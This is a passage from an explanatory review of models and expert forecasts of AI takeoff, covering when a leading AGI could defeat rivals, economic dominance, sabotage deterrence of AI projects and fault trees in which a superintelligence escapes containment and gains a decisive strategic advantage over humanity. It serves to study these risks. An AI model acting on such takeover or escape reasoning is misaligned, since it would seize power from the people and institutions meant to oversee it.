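where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about how much that lead matters. Suppose Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' algorithmic efficiency. A leader that is 35 times as efficient then wins with a probability of 97% if σ is 1, but only 71% if σ is 4. In this version, anything that widens the capability gap also raises the probability of dominance.

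### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence will last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways to handle the uncertainty. The first uses only the order of the three times from shortest to longest. The attacker is certain to win if the attack is not the longest of the three, which is true in four of the six possible orders. In their example, the lag is probably months, while the attack and defence take days. They give those four orders a combined probability of 92%, so the attacker's chance of winning is at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the attacker wins only if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

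This method favours the attacker from the start. Someone who knew nothing about the times and considered all six orders equally likely would get a probability of at least 67%.

The second method gives each time a probability distribution. If all three are normal and independent, so is the attacker's margin, LT + DT − AT. Take the earlier case, with an average lag of 15 days, an attack of 30 and a defence of 3, and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, and its standard deviation is

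√(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4 days

The attacker wins if the margin is above zero. Zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the average margin, so the probability of a win is about 0.3%. If the standard deviation of the attack time is 12 days instead of 3, the probability rises to about 17%, even though the averages stay the same. Someone who is overconfident about the attack time can therefore underestimate the attacker's chance of winning by a factor of more than 50.

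Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on research on hacking to argue that attacks will probably be quicker than defences. If a system has 100 flaws and attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker found. But if the defender finds 99 flaws and the attacker finds 10, the attacker has only a 10% chance of having found the one that remains. Offence therefore has the advantage when both sides invest little, but defence may gain it when they invest a lot. Two superintelligences could well invest a lot, which weakens the argument.

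### Whether the leader would attack

An AGI that could win might still prefer not to fight. In a fuller version of the model, the leader attacks only if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is its own estimate of the chance of victory, and V, F and N are the values it places on victory, failure and not attacking. If V is 100, N is 40 and F is 0, it attacks when p is above 40%. If retaliation or lost trade lowers F to −200, p has to be above 80%. If failure costs nothing compared with not attacking, any chance of victory is enough.

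An AGI may also not know whether it is ahead. If the leader chooses to defend, a laggard's attack succeeds only if LT + AT < DT, which is much harder to meet. Suppose an AGI knows that the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard. If attacks take six days and defences take three, its attack works only if it is the leader, so p is at most 50%. With the numbers above, a p of 50% is enough to justify attacking if F is 0 but not if F is −200.

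Additional rivals make a singleton less likely, because the attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of defeating all five. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks.

The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this omission by citing the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may fight when they can hide their strength or can't commit to a deal. A laggard that makes concessions has no guarantee that the leader won't attack later. This worry is reasonable for parties who have no reason to trust each other, but AIs might be able to make binding commitments that people can't.

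### Whether several powers would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If a single AGI dominates, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AGIs, about 10% would be aligned and could protect humanity's interests, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

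The thought experiment assumes that each AGI's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers all use similar methods, either most of the AGIs will be aligned or almost none will, and a larger population gives little protection. Even if a tenth are aligned, the other nine-tenths might win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become casualties of long wars between AIs, and that a single gamble on alignment might be safer.

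Having more AGI projects would shorten the lags between them and so make a singleton less likely. But it would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AGIs, or to detect and disable them, so it would not necessarily be safer.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens if AI makes economic growth faster than exponential. He uses the equation

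Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster, and its advantage keeps increasing. The table shows this for two economies that don't trade. They start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. The starting values are invented.

| Years | Growth rate of the larger economy | Its share of combined output |
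|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% a year | 60% |
| 10 | 15% a year | 69% |
| 15 | 60% a year | 86% |
| 16.5 | 600% a year | 98% |

The larger economy's share approaches 100% as that economy nears its singularity. But most of this increase happens at growth rates that no large economy has reached. Forethought thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

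Trade changes which economy counts as the largest. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, their bloc would have 75% and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and suggests that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

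No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world trading system would be expensive. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. But if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the relative sizes of their economies would stay the same, and a country that doubled its output every year would recover quickly. Such a country could also avoid an absolute fall in output by separating gradually.

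A more serious obstacle is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. After AGI, American companies would want to sell their AI's services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to form a bloc and extend today's controls on chip exports.

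A commenter on the LessWrong version, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much less copying because once AIs do all the research, there will be no human employees who know the secrets and no way for human spies to join the team. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is strongest while AI software is still improving. If software stops improving and factories take many more years to multiply, other countries will have time to develop equally good AI and catch up.

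A ceiling on technology would make any lead in output temporary, unless the leader had used that lead to take resources that others can't get back. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed most of the remaining solar energy could stay dominant even after its rivals matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of this energy.

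Forethought considers it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would need to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Forethought had earlier estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years. It later judged the faster rate more plausible for AI after a software intelligence explosion.

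### Competitive exclusion

Davidson's two economies grow side by side without getting in each other's way. Ecologists have equations for species that compete for the same food, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, and these can also describe AI systems that compete for chips and energy. For a system of size x with a rival of size y,

dx/dt = gx(1 − (x + cy)/K)

Here g is the growth rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the largest size the system could reach alone. The coefficient c measures how strongly each unit of the rival slows the system's growth, compared with a unit of the system itself. The rival has a matching equation with its own K.

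If c is 0.5 and both systems have the same K, they coexist. But if one system's K is more than twice the other's, the smaller system shrinks towards zero, even if nobody attacks it. If c is 0.1 because the systems mostly use different resources, this happens only if the leader's K is more than ten times the other's. If c is above 1, two systems with the same K can't coexist stably, and whichever gets ahead eliminates the other.

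Self-improvement could push a leader past such a threshold by raising its K faster than its rival's. Langley's *The Singleton Attractor* (2026), an unreviewed paper, models this by combining a self-improvement equation with Lotka-Volterra competition. The paper's own data don't support its central assumption, so it is better evidence of what the equations imply than of what will happen.

Two further assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that the ratio between the two systems' capacities keeps growing. It won't if r is below 1, if the rival can copy quickly, or if both reach the same ceiling. The second is that rivals only harm each other. If they trade, each may help the other grow, and c can be negative.

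### Why a superior AI might not be enough

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first developer of superintelligence could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objects that countering an attempt at domination usually takes less time than dominating, because a rival needs only enough technology to resist. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, DT would be much shorter than AT. But a shorter DT isn't enough to prevent domination, because the rival also has to make up the lag.

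The history of nuclear weapons supports Wu to some extent. Scientists discovered fission in 1938 but did not test a bomb until July 1945. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not gain control of the world. This is one case, and it may show only that the United States had few bombs or chose not to use them for that purpose.

Nuclear weapons might also keep a future lead from being decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance that none survives is only about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.96% chance for each warhead.

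The results might not be independent, though. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that a navy could find every nuclear submarine, or provide a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. It distinguishes a strategic monopoly, which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in other ways but could not safely threaten their survival. Only the monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

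### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals could act before the leader finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one of them a monopoly, and that expecting sabotage would deter states from seeking one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles.

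They consider this the default because data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

Deterrence makes the length of the takeoff matter again. Suppose rivals have a 20% chance (an invented figure) each month of detecting and stopping a project. The project then has a 51% chance of surviving a three-month takeoff, but only a 2% chance of surviving an 18-month one. If it would otherwise gain control 92% of the time, its overall chances of gaining control are 47% and 2%, respectively. Assuming a constant monthly chance may overstate the rivals' ability to stop a short takeoff, because they might need months to notice it and prepare.

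*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. Secrecy or better computer security could remove either condition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The 2016 essay *Paths to singleton* notes that a developer that survives a first sabotage attempt might rush ahead and neglect safety.

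### Singletons by agreement

A singleton could be a world government, such as a global democracy, as Pablo (2022) notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, so it need not result from a victory. In a comment on *Paths to singleton*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues for also counting "cooperative singletons", in which powers with different goals cooperate so closely that the world acts as one.

AIs might have ways to merge that people lack. Suppose two AIs want to avoid a destructive war, and the weaker one controls 30% of their combined resources. The stronger one could rewrite its own goals to devote up to 30% of those resources to what the weaker one wants. Alternatively, several AIs could jointly build an overseer that can take control of any of them, but only to enforce their agreement. Whether the result is a singleton or a well-policed multipolar world depends on how much authority the overseer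 has.

Treaties raise the same problem of definition. An agreement to halt work on superintelligence leaves several powers in place, but one that creates an enforcement body no state can resist may produce a singleton. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues had already rejected voluntary moratoriums in 2025. They argued that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would continue in secret without verification and the threat of force. But they think AI inspectors might eventually be able to check a rival's data centre without revealing its secrets.

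A singleton can also form through a merger or world government, so a forecast that counts only races will underestimate its probability. If the chance that one power wins control is 20%, and the chance of a merger or world government otherwise is 10%, the total probability of a singleton is 20% + 80% × 10% = 28%.

### Which quantities anyone has measured

Most of the inputs to these models are judgements or placeholders.

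| Quantity | Basis for a number |
|---|---|
| Lag between developers | Comparisons of public models, from weeks to about eight months |
| Attack and defence times | Invented examples and general arguments about hacking |
| Value a leader places on attacking | None |
| Present shares of world output | Economic statistics |
| American share after AGI | Analogy with Britain's industrial revolution |
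| Speed of copying after AGI | Past catch-up growth, in very different conditions |
| Doubling time of physical capital after AGI | Forethought's rough estimate of a year |
| Strength of competition between AIs, c | None |
| Chance that sabotage succeeds | None |

The missing attack time matters most for a contest between AGIs. Suppose the lag is four months and a defence takes one month. The leader then wins if its attack takes less than five months. If the attack could take anywhere from one month to 100, with every doubling equally likely, the leader has a 35% chance of winning. If the range starts at one week instead, the chance is 51%.

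## Expert judgement as input and check

Models of takeoff need numbers for things that nobody has measured, such as how long an attack would take. Experts can estimate these numbers, and their judgements can also be used to check a model's results, but the same judgements can't be used for both. Forethought drew partly on surveys of AI researchers to choose its range for the initial speed-up, so researchers' agreement with the results would partly reflect their own views that went into the model.

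### METR's pilot study

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel had 8 experts on AI or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events of many kinds. METR asked them how likely it was that effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would require at least three times the earlier pace. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

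A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. An explosion that began late in 2028 would count only if it were fast enough to offset the slower months before it, so these figures are weak evidence about whether an explosion will ever happen.

They also don't necessarily conflict with the simulations' higher figures. Forethought's 57% probability of three years of progress in one year assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers. Someone who accepts that figure, and thinks nothing else could triple the pace, would reach the experts' 20% by giving full automation a 35% chance (0.20/0.57) of coming early enough. For the superforecasters' 8%, the chance would be 14%. The comparison is rough because Forethought measures progress differently and over one year instead of two.

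With eight experts, one person's answer can change the median substantially. Suppose they had answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which gives a median of 20%. If the person who answered 10% had answered 40% instead, the median would be 32.5%. METR warns that some of its results are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The pilot is also more than a year old, and METR has since estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement has about doubled.

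### Which evidence would move people

METR also asked both groups what they would forecast if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, which reduced the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes from this that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

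The panel thought RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would be much less informative. Many participants already expected AI to beat people at it by 2027, and an event that people expect can't change their minds much when it happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a tripling an 8% chance, and would lower this to 2% if AI failed some test. The 8% has to be the average of the forecasts after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each is. Passing would therefore raise the forecast to 18% if the forecaster had given a pass a 37.5% chance, but only to 8.7% if they had given it a 90% chance.

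A third condition was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. If that condition were met, the experts in the pilot thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They disagreed about what happens after automation, which in the growth models depends on r and the bottlenecks.

The two groups disagreed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption in one year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the question.

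### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys much larger groups. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal answered at least one question. Each participant got one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and about 300 people answered each one. For two of the questions, participants had to assume "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

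| Assumption | What researchers judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all research and development | Whether feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years | 29% likely, 24% about even, 47% unlikely |
| HLMI exists | Whether global technological improvement will "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" | Median 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
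| HLMI exists | Whether there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" | Median 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

For the first question, researchers read a short version of the argument and chose a range for the probability that it was "broadly correct". The midpoints of these ranges average about 44%.

None of these figures is a probability of an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. The first two questions are about technology as a whole, which could lag well behind AI software. The last two measure time from HLMI, which includes physical work. AI could automate its own research years before HLMI, and much of the takeoff might be over by the time HLMI arrives.

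The wording of a question also has a large effect on forecasts. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *task*, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When it asked other participants about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, with dates of 2042 and 2098. The forecast for tasks moved by only five years between the rounds, while the two questions in the newest round gave dates 56 years apart. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts doesn't know the reason either.

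In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents. This shows how much respondents disagree, but not which question they understood better.

Researchers don't agree on whether some of these events have already happened. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 about AI that recursively improves itself with little human involvement. About 26% thought it already existed, 21% expected it within two years and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed.

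### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

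These dates concern when a takeoff might start or finish. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative about its speed. When the survey opened, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. The second allows three or four years for the rise from 3.4 to 8 hours, which is only a little more than one doubling. Together, the medians imply that progress slows sharply, though medians from separate questions needn't reflect any one person's view.

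While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly reached the forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months to go.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

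Not every group has made this mistake. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The participants were self-selected, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were more bullish than most researchers.

Many experts in this record expected AI to reach particular scores later than it did, which is a good reason to move start dates earlier. It doesn't justify raising every expert's probability of a fast takeoff, because someone who predicts every milestone two years too late could still be right about whether the time between milestones will shrink.

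### Who answers

The people who answer a survey can affect the result as much as the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. The newest AI Impacts survey may have the opposite problem. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and Portfolio reports that staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Those staff see most of the automation of AI research.

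Audiences with a special interest in AI risk can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

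### Odds on one power or many

There is far less expert judgement on the number of powers. No large survey appears to have included a direct question about how likely a singleton is by a given date, and the nearest substitutes cover other questions.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible. One scenario was a single AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. If someone gave this scenario 25%, and thought a catastrophe had a 20% chance, the probability of a catastrophe caused by such an AI would be 5%. That figure would not include cases where such an AI emerges without causing a catastrophe.

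*Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) reports a survey of experts on the conditions under which advanced AI might develop. It distinguishes three ways the technology could be distributed when it first appears: widely available through open-source networks, shared among leading companies in several countries, or confined to one laboratory or government programme. Participants were more confident about a world with many AI agents than about one with a single powerful agent. This is some evidence for a multipolar start, but the distribution could later change if rivals catch up with a single laboratory or one of several companies pulls ahead.

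Other studies show that experts worry about concentrated power. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and concentrated power was among the concerns they raised most often. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts gave the centralisation of power a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions. The study counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so the harm could occur without anyone coming close to dominating the world.

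That leaves individuals. A forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, is unusual in giving odds for the number of powers and showing the calculation:

| Outcome | Chance that the leading project attempts it | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nation controls the future | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| No nation gains a decisive strategic advantage | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |
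| Existential catastrophe | – | – | 58% |

The 17% excludes cases where a single AI disempowers humanity, though that AI would also be a singleton. If every catastrophe ended that way, the post's probability of a singleton would be 75%. The multipolar outcome also includes a joint project in which the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together, which could arguably count as a singleton. The fractions are one person's opinion and are not based on data.

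Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60% probability that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. AI Futures Project announced in the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives no odds on how fast self-improvement would then go, because he doesn't think anyone knows. He thinks it could stall for lack of compute or "go vertical".

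### Combining several forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give an intelligence explosion probabilities of 1%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 27% and the median is 20%. A third method is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. The three odds are 0.0101, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.156, which corresponds to a probability of 13%.

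| Method | Forecasts of 1%, 20% and 60% | Forecasts of 0.1%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 7% |

The geometric mean is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which has almost no effect on the other two methods. This sensitivity is an advantage if the most sceptical forecaster has good reasons, but it also lets one overconfident forecaster lower the result substantially. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled probability zero.

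The geometric mean also responds consistently to new evidence. If a test result triples each forecaster's odds, the pooled odds triple too, and the pooled probability rises from 13% to 32%. The arithmetic mean rises from 27% to 43%, which only doubles its odds. But the arithmetic mean is the correct probability if exactly one of the three forecasters has the right model and each is equally likely to be that one.

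Medians also cause a problem when there are several scenarios, because they need not add up to 100%. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to divide their probability among five long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which total 75%, while the means added up to 100%. A modeller who uses medians for the singleton, multipolar and other outcomes would have to rescale them.

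None of these methods corrects an error that the forecasters share. If all three had taken their view of r from the same paper, a mistake in that paper would affect all three forecasts, and the forecasts would provide much less evidence than three independent ones.

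## Combining the parts into scenario probabilities

The probability of a whole scenario, such as a fast takeoff that ends in a singleton, depends on how long the takeoff lasts, how far ahead the leader is and what it can do with its lead. To combine uncertain estimates of these factors, AI researchers have borrowed some methods from engineers who assess nuclear reactors and spacecraft.

### Fault trees

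A fault tree starts from an outcome and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Logic gates connect the events. Under an AND gate, the outcome happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while under an OR gate one of them is enough. If two independent events each have a 50% chance, the outcome has a 25% chance under an AND gate and a 75% chance under an OR gate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

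Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI and called it ASI-PATH. The outcome at the top is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that arose through self-improvement. AND gates connect it to six conditions:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
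- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals on its own.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The conditions up to the failure of containment describe a takeoff that ends in dominance, and some of them break down into smaller conditions. The seed AI could have a new design, emulate a whole human brain or be something else, so an OR gate joins these options. Brain emulation needs an AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model. A takeoff could be hard (too fast for people to intervene) or soft, and either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum also include decisions, such as setting up review boards for risky projects, that could change the odds of particular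 events.

ASI-PATH contains no probabilities, since every event in it is either true or false. Suppose a modeller gives the three takeoff conditions probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity is then 24%. Because the tree allows for "one or more" superintelligences, this 24% includes cases where several of them overpower humanity and then compete with each other. The modeller would have to add another layer to separate a singleton from a multipolar outcome.

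The gates can be uncertain as well as the probabilities. Barrett and Baum don't know whether safe goals require measures both before and during the takeoff, or whether either would be enough. They mark this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. Their description of the containment gate is also ambiguous. They write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but then restate this as requiring both. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, containment has a 75% chance of failing with an OR gate and a 25% chance with an AND gate. AND makes more sense, since a superintelligence has to exist before it can escape.

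### Event trees, Bayesian networks and simulation

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with one event, such as the full automation of AI research, and branching at each later question. The probability of each branch can depend on everything before it, so an event tree works well for a short sequence of events in a known order. Longer sequences become unwieldy because ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths.

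A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. If an arrow runs from takeoff speed to the front-runner's lead, for example, the modeller specifies a separate distribution of leads for each speed. Networks are best for modelling causes that affect several variables and for learning from evidence, because evidence about one variable can change the probabilities of the others. News that the lead has grown to two years would make dominance more likely, and might also make a fast takeoff more likely.

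Jackson and colleagues point out that the tables can grow exponentially and that the arrows can't form a loop. The second drawback is awkward because a takeoff is itself a feedback loop. A modeller can get around it by including a separate copy of each variable for every month, but this makes the network much larger.

A Monte Carlo simulation of the whole chain avoids this problem by updating each developer's progress, any leaks between developers and any attacks month by month. This is the best method when timing matters, as when a rival might finish its defence days before an attack. But it needs a rule for every step, including political decisions that nobody knows how to put into an equation. A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests using mathematical models for technical questions and wargames or expert judgement for political ones. Physicists can model nuclear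 fission, for example, but not whether a government will decide to build a bomb. A takeoff model could likewise calculate speed from growth equations and take the leader's chance of dominance from wargames.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks network

The project described in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is probably the most detailed attempt to map these questions together. It built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of disagreements about AI risk. The project's team turned the arguments into a network in Analytica, a program for building models out of linked boxes. An arrow means that information about one box affects the probabilities in another, not necessarily that one causes the other.

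*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part of the network that covers takeoff. That part's four outputs concern the period around the first AI that can do almost all economically useful information work.

The first output is whether there will be an intelligence explosion, which MTAIR defines as growth that becomes almost vertical over a large range. Software alone can cause one if improvements don't get harder too quickly, if there is no ceiling just above human level, and if progress depends on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. These conditions correspond roughly to the growth models' r, efficiency ceiling and generation time. AI that designs better hardware can also cause an explosion, because better hardware increases the number of AIs designing hardware. The network leaves out the case Davidson and colleagues model, in which software and chips accelerate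 together although neither would alone. The project acknowledges this omission in its notes.

Another output is whether capability will jump suddenly without any self-improvement. This could happen if the last missing piece makes everything else work. For example, a brain emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the finished version's abilities. A jump is also more likely if few breakthroughs remain. The team tentatively defines "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller advances.

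The network then estimates how fast the economy will grow. Growth becomes roughly hyperbolic if there is an explosion, and otherwise moves to a faster exponential rate. The team planned to estimate that rate from the agricultural and industrial revolutions and adjust it for how hard further improvements are to make.

The last output is whether capability will be spread among many comparable systems or concentrated in a few. A sudden jump favours concentration because one project would presumably make it first. High fixed costs and secrecy also favour concentration, while easy imitation and trade in improvements favour a wider spread. A faster takeoff also makes concentration more likely, although all projects might accelerate equally.

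The team used these outputs to summarise the public views of Yudkowsky, Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, along with those of a typical sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Hyperbolic, with no significant slower doublings first | Hyperbolic, after doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
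| Capability spread among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion but disagree about whether capability will be concentrated.

The MTAIR team had only just begun to add numbers to this structure. The interactive model it released in 2023 used six steps from a report by Joe Carlsmith instead of the takeoff network. The steps run from the feasibility of strategically capable AI to an existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers implied a median estimate of a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a later project, AMTAIR, which aims to automate the slow work of turning written arguments into models like this.

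Neither ASI-PATH nor the published parts of MTAIR give a joint probability for takeoff speed and the number of powers afterwards. Takahashi draws a graph of the routes to his four scenarios but doesn't attach probabilities to them. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives odds for the number of powers but doesn't break them down by takeoff speed.

### A worked estimate

An event tree can produce a joint estimate of this kind. The following example is only an illustration, and all its inputs are invented.

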